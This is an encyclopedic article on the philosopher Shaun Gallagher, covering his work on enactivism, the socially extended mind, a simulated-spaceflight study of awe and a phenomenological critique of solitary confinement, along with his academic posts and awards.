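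Newborns' ability to connect the senses also suggested an answer to a question that the Irish writer William Molyneux put to Locke in 1688. Would a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, recognise them on first seeing them? Gallagher said they would in principle, because sight and touch are connected from the start. He thought they would fail in practice, because the visual cortex needs visual experience in the first weeks of life to develop properly, and people who gain sight later have missed it. Both reviewers thought this chapter was one of the best.

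Smith agreed that people often perceive what others feel, but found a gap in Gallagher's case against the view that they infer it. Gallagher had pointed out that in ordinary dealings with others, people are not aware of forming hypotheses. His opponents can say that the inference is unconscious. Gallagher answered that predicting and explaining are things a person does, not processes in a brain. Smith replied that a person may do something without being conscious of it. So Gallagher cannot settle the question by describing experience, though Smith acknowledged that Gallagher had other arguments.

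*Action and Interaction* (2020) is Gallagher's fullest statement of his view that people understand one another mainly by interacting, with the help of shared situations and stories, and only sometimes by working out what is in somebody's mind. He also extends the view to politics, arguing that if people become independent agents through their relations with others, injustice can consist in damage to those relations as well as in an unfair distribution of goods.

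### From phenomenology to enactivism

*The Phenomenological Mind* (2008), written with Dan Zahavi, is an introduction to the philosophy of mind that starts from experience. Its central claim is that scientists need a careful description of an experience, such as perceiving or remembering, to know what they are trying to explain, and that phenomenology has methods for providing one. A third edition is dated 2021, and by 2022 the book had appeared in nine other languages. Gallagher alone wrote *Phenomenology* (2012), a textbook on the tradition, and *Performance/Art* (2021), which is based on four lectures about skilled performance that he gave in Venice.

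In *Enactivist Interventions* (2017), Gallagher applied the enactivist view to imagining and reasoning as well as perceiving. On this view, the brain does not have to build an internal model of a cup before a hand can reach for it. The view created some difficulty for his earlier distinction between a body image, used for perception, and a body schema, used for action. De Vignemont had pointed out in 2009 that if perception and action are inseparable, as enactivists hold, there may be no reason to divide the two. Gallagher can still use the two terms for different functions of one connected system, but it is harder for him to treat them as separate systems.

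In 2019 *Philosophical Studies* published his summary of the book, three commentaries and his replies. The critics were mostly allies, so the discussion was about what enactivism is and how much it can explain. Louise Barrett and Anthony Chemero had both written books against the idea that the mind is a computer in the head, and Daniel Hutto works with Gallagher at the University of Wollongong in Australia.

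Gallagher had suggested treating enactivism as a philosophy of nature, a general way of thinking about living things in their surroundings, because a view that covers brain, body and environment together is hard to test piece by piece. Barrett, who studies primate behaviour, thought the consequences for science were more drastic, and that some researchers would have to give up assumptions their work depends on. She also suggested that enactivists, who already borrow from the American pragmatists, might learn from behaviourism. Chemero and his co-author Amanda Corris approached the book from ecological psychology, which studies the actions an animal's surroundings make possible.

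Hutto's commentary dealt with mathematics, which is difficult for any theory that starts from bodily action. Gallagher treats even abstract thought as a skilled practice, in which symbols and diagrams offer a trained person possible next steps. This plausibly describes how someone works through a proof, but it does less to explain why the proof is correct, and an opponent who believes in mental representations will want an explanation.

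*Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023) is a short survey of the field and its critics. Gallagher's central suggestion is that enactivism can be brought together with other embodied theories, partly through predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Many supporters of that idea think of the predictions as an internal model of the world, so enactivists would need to interpret them differently.

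### The socially extended mind

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated the extended mind with the example of a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook for addresses. In *The socially extended mind*, Gallagher (2013) extended the idea from notebooks and other devices to institutions such as legal systems, schools and science. He also dropped the requirement that the outside part should do the same job as something in the head. He focused instead on how people engage with an institution and what it enables them to think.

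A judge deciding whether a contract is binding uses statutes, earlier cases, rules of evidence and other people's testimony, and without a legal system the question would not exist. Gallagher concludes that the legal system can be part of the thinking that leads to her decision. A critic can accept this description of how she decides and still say that only the judge is thinking, just as a swimmer needs water but the water is not part of the swimmer. Gallagher's best reply is that the water may be part of the swimming, which is why he describes cognition as an activity. It is less clear whether this is a discovery about minds or a decision about how to use the word "cognition".

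The idea of the socially extended mind is useful in practice even to people who reject the stronger claim. If institutions shape how their members reason, one can ask whether a particular court or school improves that reasoning or restricts it. Gallagher recommends the idea for this purpose to critical theorists, who study how social arrangements limit people's freedom.

In *Economic reasoning and interaction in socially extended market institutions* (2019), Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca applied the idea to markets. They argued that a market extends the reasoning of buyers and sellers rather than just influencing it from outside, so nobody in a market reasons entirely alone. Petracca and Gallagher then proposed the concept of "cognitive institutions" as an alternative to the work of the economist Douglass North, who had explained institutions partly through shared mental models.

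*Post-Northian institutional economics* accepted much of this programme but rejected the definition of cognitive institutions as shared mental processes. It offered a definition that emphasises the way many different participants produce them together. Another suggestion was to return to North's own definition of institutions as the "rules of the game". In *Norms are relational* (2025), Petracca and Gallagher took this up and asked where an institution's norms are found. Their answer, that norms are relational, fits Gallagher's general view that such things depend on what people do together.

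In October 2025 Gallagher told Sosis that he was writing a book on the philosophy of mind with Albert Newen. He said he had also just finished a book on the socially extended mind and institutional economics with "Enrico and Antonio", presumably Petracca and Antonio Mastrogiorgio. That book was then under review, and it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

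## Posts, research projects and honours since 2003

Gallagher chaired the philosophy department at the University of Central Florida, in Orlando, from 2003 to 2008, and directed the cognitive science programme there in 2003–05 and 2009–10. He also began working with the university's Institute for Simulation and Training, a research centre for modelling and simulation.

His projects now needed much more money than his small grants at Canisius had provided. By March 2022, Gallagher counted $1.4 million in outside funding as principal investigator and another $4.1 million as co-investigator. The largest grant, $1.4 million from the National Science Foundation (2011–14), funded a science-centre programme that taught physics through whole-body movement in a partly virtual environment.

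### Memphis, Wollongong and the shorter appointments

Gallagher took up the Moss Chair at Memphis in 2011 and teaches doctoral students almost exclusively. The dissertations he has directed there include work on jazz improvisation, dance, empathy in animals and his own pattern theory of self. The university's *Phenomenology* page lists visiting doctoral students from Bochum, Copenhagen, Palermo and Tokyo, among other places. Gallagher told Sosis that the department had awarded more than twenty doctorates to African Americans. He also cited a 2014 study, which he called somewhat out of date, that ranked Memphis first among American universities for philosophy doctorates earned by African Americans and by women.

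Since 2014 he has also been a professorial fellow at the University of Wollongong in Australia. He spends about a month there each year, apart from the pandemic years, and works mainly with Daniel Hutto on enactivism. Hutto led their project "Minds in skilled performance", which the Australian Research Council funded with AU$263,000 in 2017. Philosophers disagree about how much experts think while they perform. A pianist who attends to her fingers may stumble, but she still has to listen and adjust to the other players. In 2020 Gallagher and Somogy Varga wrote about the "meshed architecture" of performance, the idea that deliberate control and trained habit work together. Around the same time he published with colleagues on actors, dancers and musicians.

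Several other universities gave him part-time or honorary posts. He was a research professor at Hertfordshire in England (2007–15) and an honorary professor of philosophy at Copenhagen (2010–15) and Durham (2013–16). He was also an honorary professor of health sciences at Tromsø in Norway (2013–19), and his publications from about that time include studies of exercise for people with multiple sclerosis and of how people move after losing a lot of weight. Since 2019 he has repeatedly visited Rome, where he works with psychologists and neuroscientists at Sapienza and with philosophers at Roma Tre. In 2026 Gallagher's website still listed his posts at Memphis and Wollongong as current.

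### Awe and wonder in simulated space

From 2011 to 2013 the John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on what it calls the "Big Questions", paid $300,000 for Gallagher and his colleagues to study astronauts' experiences of seeing Earth from space. Astronauts often say that the sight changed them, and some call the experience spiritual. The University of Central Florida's announcement, *spiritual experiences in space*, described the project as the first scientific study of its kind. io9's *An Easy $300,000 for Sense of Wonder in a Box* quoted the blogger P. Z. Myers, who mocked the grant by suggesting that the foundation was really testing whether money could make university administrators drool at the word "spirituality".

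The researchers first sorted the experiences described in astronauts' journals and interviews into categories such as elation, nostalgia, feeling overwhelmed and feeling connected to something. They defined awe as a direct, initial feeling on encountering something incomprehensible or sublime, and wonder as the more reflective feeling of being unable to fit it into a familiar framework.

In *Methodological lessons in neurophenomenology*, Bockelman, Reinerman-Jones and Gallagher (2013) describe the first experiment. The team built a set that looked like the inside of the International Space Station. Each participant put on sensors for brain activity and heart rate, sat in a stationary chair through a countdown and the sounds of a launch, and watched views of space on screens in the walls. Afterwards, a philosophy graduate student asked them what the experience had been like.

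The interviews adapted Varela's neurophenomenology by training the interviewer instead of the participants. The interviewer used open questions to help participants describe what had happened without suggesting an answer. The technique came from Claire Petitmengin, who had interviewed nine people with epilepsy over eighteen months. They learned to notice faint early signs of a seizure and could sometimes act in time to stop it.

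The 43 participants in the first experiment saw Earth shrink slowly to a blue marble, and also travelled through deep space with only stars in view. According to the University of Central Florida project report, the view of Earth produced more awe, wonder and religious feeling. It also produced more beta activity, a brain-wave pattern that researchers associate with attention. Participants who had felt no awe sounded bored in interviews and showed more theta activity, which the researchers took as a sign of drowsiness.

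The comparison between people who felt awe and people who did not is weak, however. The project report mentions "both non-experiencers", so the second group apparently had two members. In the preliminary results that Bockelman and colleagues published, more religious participants were more likely to report awe and wonder at the sight of Earth, but in the project report, the people who felt no awe scored higher on religious traits. The second group's size may explain this contradiction, since reclassifying a single participant could change the result. The finding that Earth moved people more than empty space is more secure, since it does not depend on that group.

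Bockelman and colleagues also acknowledged that the launch story, the set and the walk to a different room for the interview could all have affected what people felt, and that the experiment could not separate these influences. They added that the specialists had worked in sequence, each handing over to the next without always understanding the whole study.

In the second, simpler experiment, 73 participants watched a seven-minute simulation on a portable immersive display. Some rose into space from their own campus, while others started in darkness, then saw a reddish African landscape, which a few took for Mars. The researchers wanted to know whether starting from home would change the experience. The two groups did not differ significantly in the awe, wonder, curiosity or humility they reported, but their brain activity differed, even near the end when they were looking at similar views.

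That difference is hard to interpret. The researchers considered three explanations for one part of it, a larger drop in alpha waves among participants who started from the campus. These participants may have found the fast movement over land unpleasant, directed their gaze differently, or paid more attention. Some had been looking for their route home or a girlfriend's apartment. The project report goes further and suggests that spiritual people "literally" see the world differently, because brain activity linked to vision varied with whether participants called themselves spiritual or logical. This correlation does not show that the two groups saw anything different.

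Gallagher later summarised the results more confidently, writing in *The unaffordable and the sublime* (2022) that the simulation had reproduced all the varied experiences astronauts report on seeing Earth from orbit. He gave the number of participants as 104, although the two experiments had 116 in total, perhaps because some did not give usable interviews. His claim is plausible if it means that people used the same kinds of description. The interviews did not measure intensity, so they cannot show that seven minutes in a simulator feels much like being in orbit. The coders also worked from categories drawn from astronauts, which made similarities easier to find than differences. A 2018 virtual-reality study, *Are You Awed Yet?*, used the same 34 categories, and its participants' statements fitted only 12 of them.

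Gallagher and four colleagues presented the project in *A Neurophenomenology of Awe and Wonder* (2015). In the subtitle they call for a "non-reductionist cognitive science", one that does not try to explain experience by the brain alone. The project supports this mainly as a research method, because without the interviews the researchers would have had no good way to tell from the brain recordings who had felt awe and who had been falling asleep.

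### Robots and AI

At Central Florida, Gallagher was also a co-investigator on a $775,000 project about social cues in teams of people and robots (2010–14). In "Social cognition and social robots" (2007), he had questioned whether designers should model such robots on theory theory or simulation theory, since he thought neither explained how people usually understand one another. His remarks on AI are mostly about its users. In 2024 he told niin & näin that a technology can be transparent in three ways: people can use it without noticing it, know how it works, or understand what it is doing to them. He said AI may lack the third kind, because a tool that is easy to use might change people's minds, or even "hijack" them, in ways they did not expect. He also doubted that anyone could upload a mind to a computer, since the idea treats the body as unimportant to who a person is. In October 2025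 he joked to Sosis that they should ask ChatGPT about the future of philosophy, but he also said that new technologies may force philosophers to rethink certain issues and that "the new AI" would probably do so.

### Solitary confinement

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but lawyers have never agreed on what "cruel" means. In *The cruel and unusual phenomenology of solitary confinement*, Gallagher (2014) proposed to clarify the word by examining how isolation affects prisoners' experience.

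Gallagher argues that the self is relational, meaning that dealings with others help to form it and continue to sustain it in adult life. Some early prison administrators expected isolation to reform inmates by turning their thoughts inward, which makes sense if a self is complete without other people.

He draws on three phenomenologists to support this. Heidegger held that human existence is shared from the start, so even being alone is a way of being related to others. Husserl thought that people experience an object as real partly because they sense that others could see it from other sides. Merleau-Ponty described how one person's body responds to another's before either thinks about it. Gallagher also notes that babies become upset when their mother's face stops responding to them, and that an unexpectedly large minority of children from Romania's orphanages under Ceauşescu developed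 symptoms resembling autism. Such children often improved once they had company and care.

If Gallagher is right, isolation should disturb not only a prisoner's mood but also the body, the sense that the world is real, and the self. He found reports of all three. A guard told Charles Dickens in the nineteenth century that isolated prisoners staggered as if drunk and sometimes could not hold a pen to sign their names. Modern prisoners have described walls that bulge and wire mesh that seems to vibrate. In a study of 100 inmates at California's Pelican Bay prison, 91 per cent suffered from anxiety, 77 per cent from chronic depression, and 70 per cent felt close to an emotional breakdown.

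Isolation also makes it harder for people to tell their life story. Gallagher lists four abilities this requires: putting events in order, referring to oneself, remembering one's past, and reflecting on what it means. Prisoners in solitary confinement report a distorted sense of time, confusion about where their body ends, poor memory and difficulty concentrating, so all four abilities are at risk. They may also have nobody to tell the story to. Applying his pattern theory, Gallagher concludes that isolation harms every kind of element that makes up a self, from bodily processes to relationships and surroundings.

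In a 1972 death-penalty case, Supreme Court Justice William Brennan set out four signs of a cruel and unusual punishment: it degrades human dignity, is arbitrary, is rejected by society, or is unnecessary. He expected judges to weigh the four together, and the first was the hardest to define. Gallagher argued that solitary confinement clearly degrades dignity because it destroys a person's self, and that this alone should be enough to rule it out.

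The prison evidence shows serious suffering more clearly than it shows the cause. Gallagher presents the Pelican Bay figures without comparing the men to other prisoners or to themselves before isolation, and some may already have been ill. Peter Scharff Smith, whose review of the research Gallagher relies on, found substantial harm to many prisoners but said that it varied with the length and conditions of isolation and with the person. A court could accept all of this and still allow a few days of solitary confinement.

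Gallagher's use of Heidegger also raises a difficulty. If being with others is part of the structure of human existence, even when a person is alone, it is unclear how a prison could damage it. Gallagher responds by calling people "hard-wired" for others, which allows for something to go wrong, but he admits that Heidegger would not have used the term. The argument therefore depends more on the cases of infants, orphans and prisoners than on Heidegger. The pattern theory also sets no threshold for how many elements must fail before a self is destroyed, and a judge would need one.

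The theory has a practical consequence even if, as a critic might also say, we don't need it to know that anxiety and hallucinations are cruel. If the main harm comes from losing other people, a larger cell or a television will not do much to repair it.

In April 2014 Gallagher held a workshop at Memphis on torture and solitary confinement, and in 2015 and 2020 he gave the Trent Centre for Human Rights expert advice on unpaid legal work that concerned autism and solitary confinement. His article had compared the movement problems found in solitary confinement and in autism, but he said that isolation does not produce autism in prisoners, and that only further research could show whether the movement problems were really alike.

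### The Humboldt award and other honours

In November 2011 Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation chose Gallagher as one of the first winners of its Anneliese Maier Research Award, named after a German historian of science. Each winner received €250,000 for five years of collaboration with researchers in Germany. The foundation had planned five awards but made seven because so many of the 90 nominees were excellent, according to its announcement, *Anneliese Maier Research Award Winners 2012* (2011). A colleague in Germany had to nominate each candidate, according to the foundation's *Dossier Anneliese Maier Research Award*.

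Gallagher's host was Albert Newen at Ruhr University Bochum, where Gallagher had given the first Rudolf Carnap Lecture in 2007. According to the Humboldt Foundation, the funding began on 1 June 2012. The award helped to pay for a spring school on the philosophy of mind at Bochum in March 2017 and a conference on enactivism at Memphis in March 2018. During the same years Gallagher co-supervised doctoral students at Bochum and worked with Newen on the handbook of 4E cognition.

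Counted from June 2012, Gallagher's five-year Anneliese Maier award would have ended in mid-2017, but he, the University of Memphis and Ruhr University Bochum all date it to 2012–18. He was still spending the money in March 2018, on the Memphis conference, so the foundation most likely gave him extra time to use the original sum. The foundation also made its last Anneliese Maier awards in 2018, so the end of his award is easy to confuse with the end of the programme.

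In 2018 the Wenhui Forum, run by a Shanghai newspaper, and the World Congress of Philosophy in Beijing named Gallagher one of 24 leading world philosophers. The University of Copenhagen gave him an honorary doctorate on 12 November 2021. He had joined the advisory board of its Center for Subjectivity Research in 2002, was a visiting professor at the university each spring from 2004 to 2006, and became an honorary professor there in 2010.
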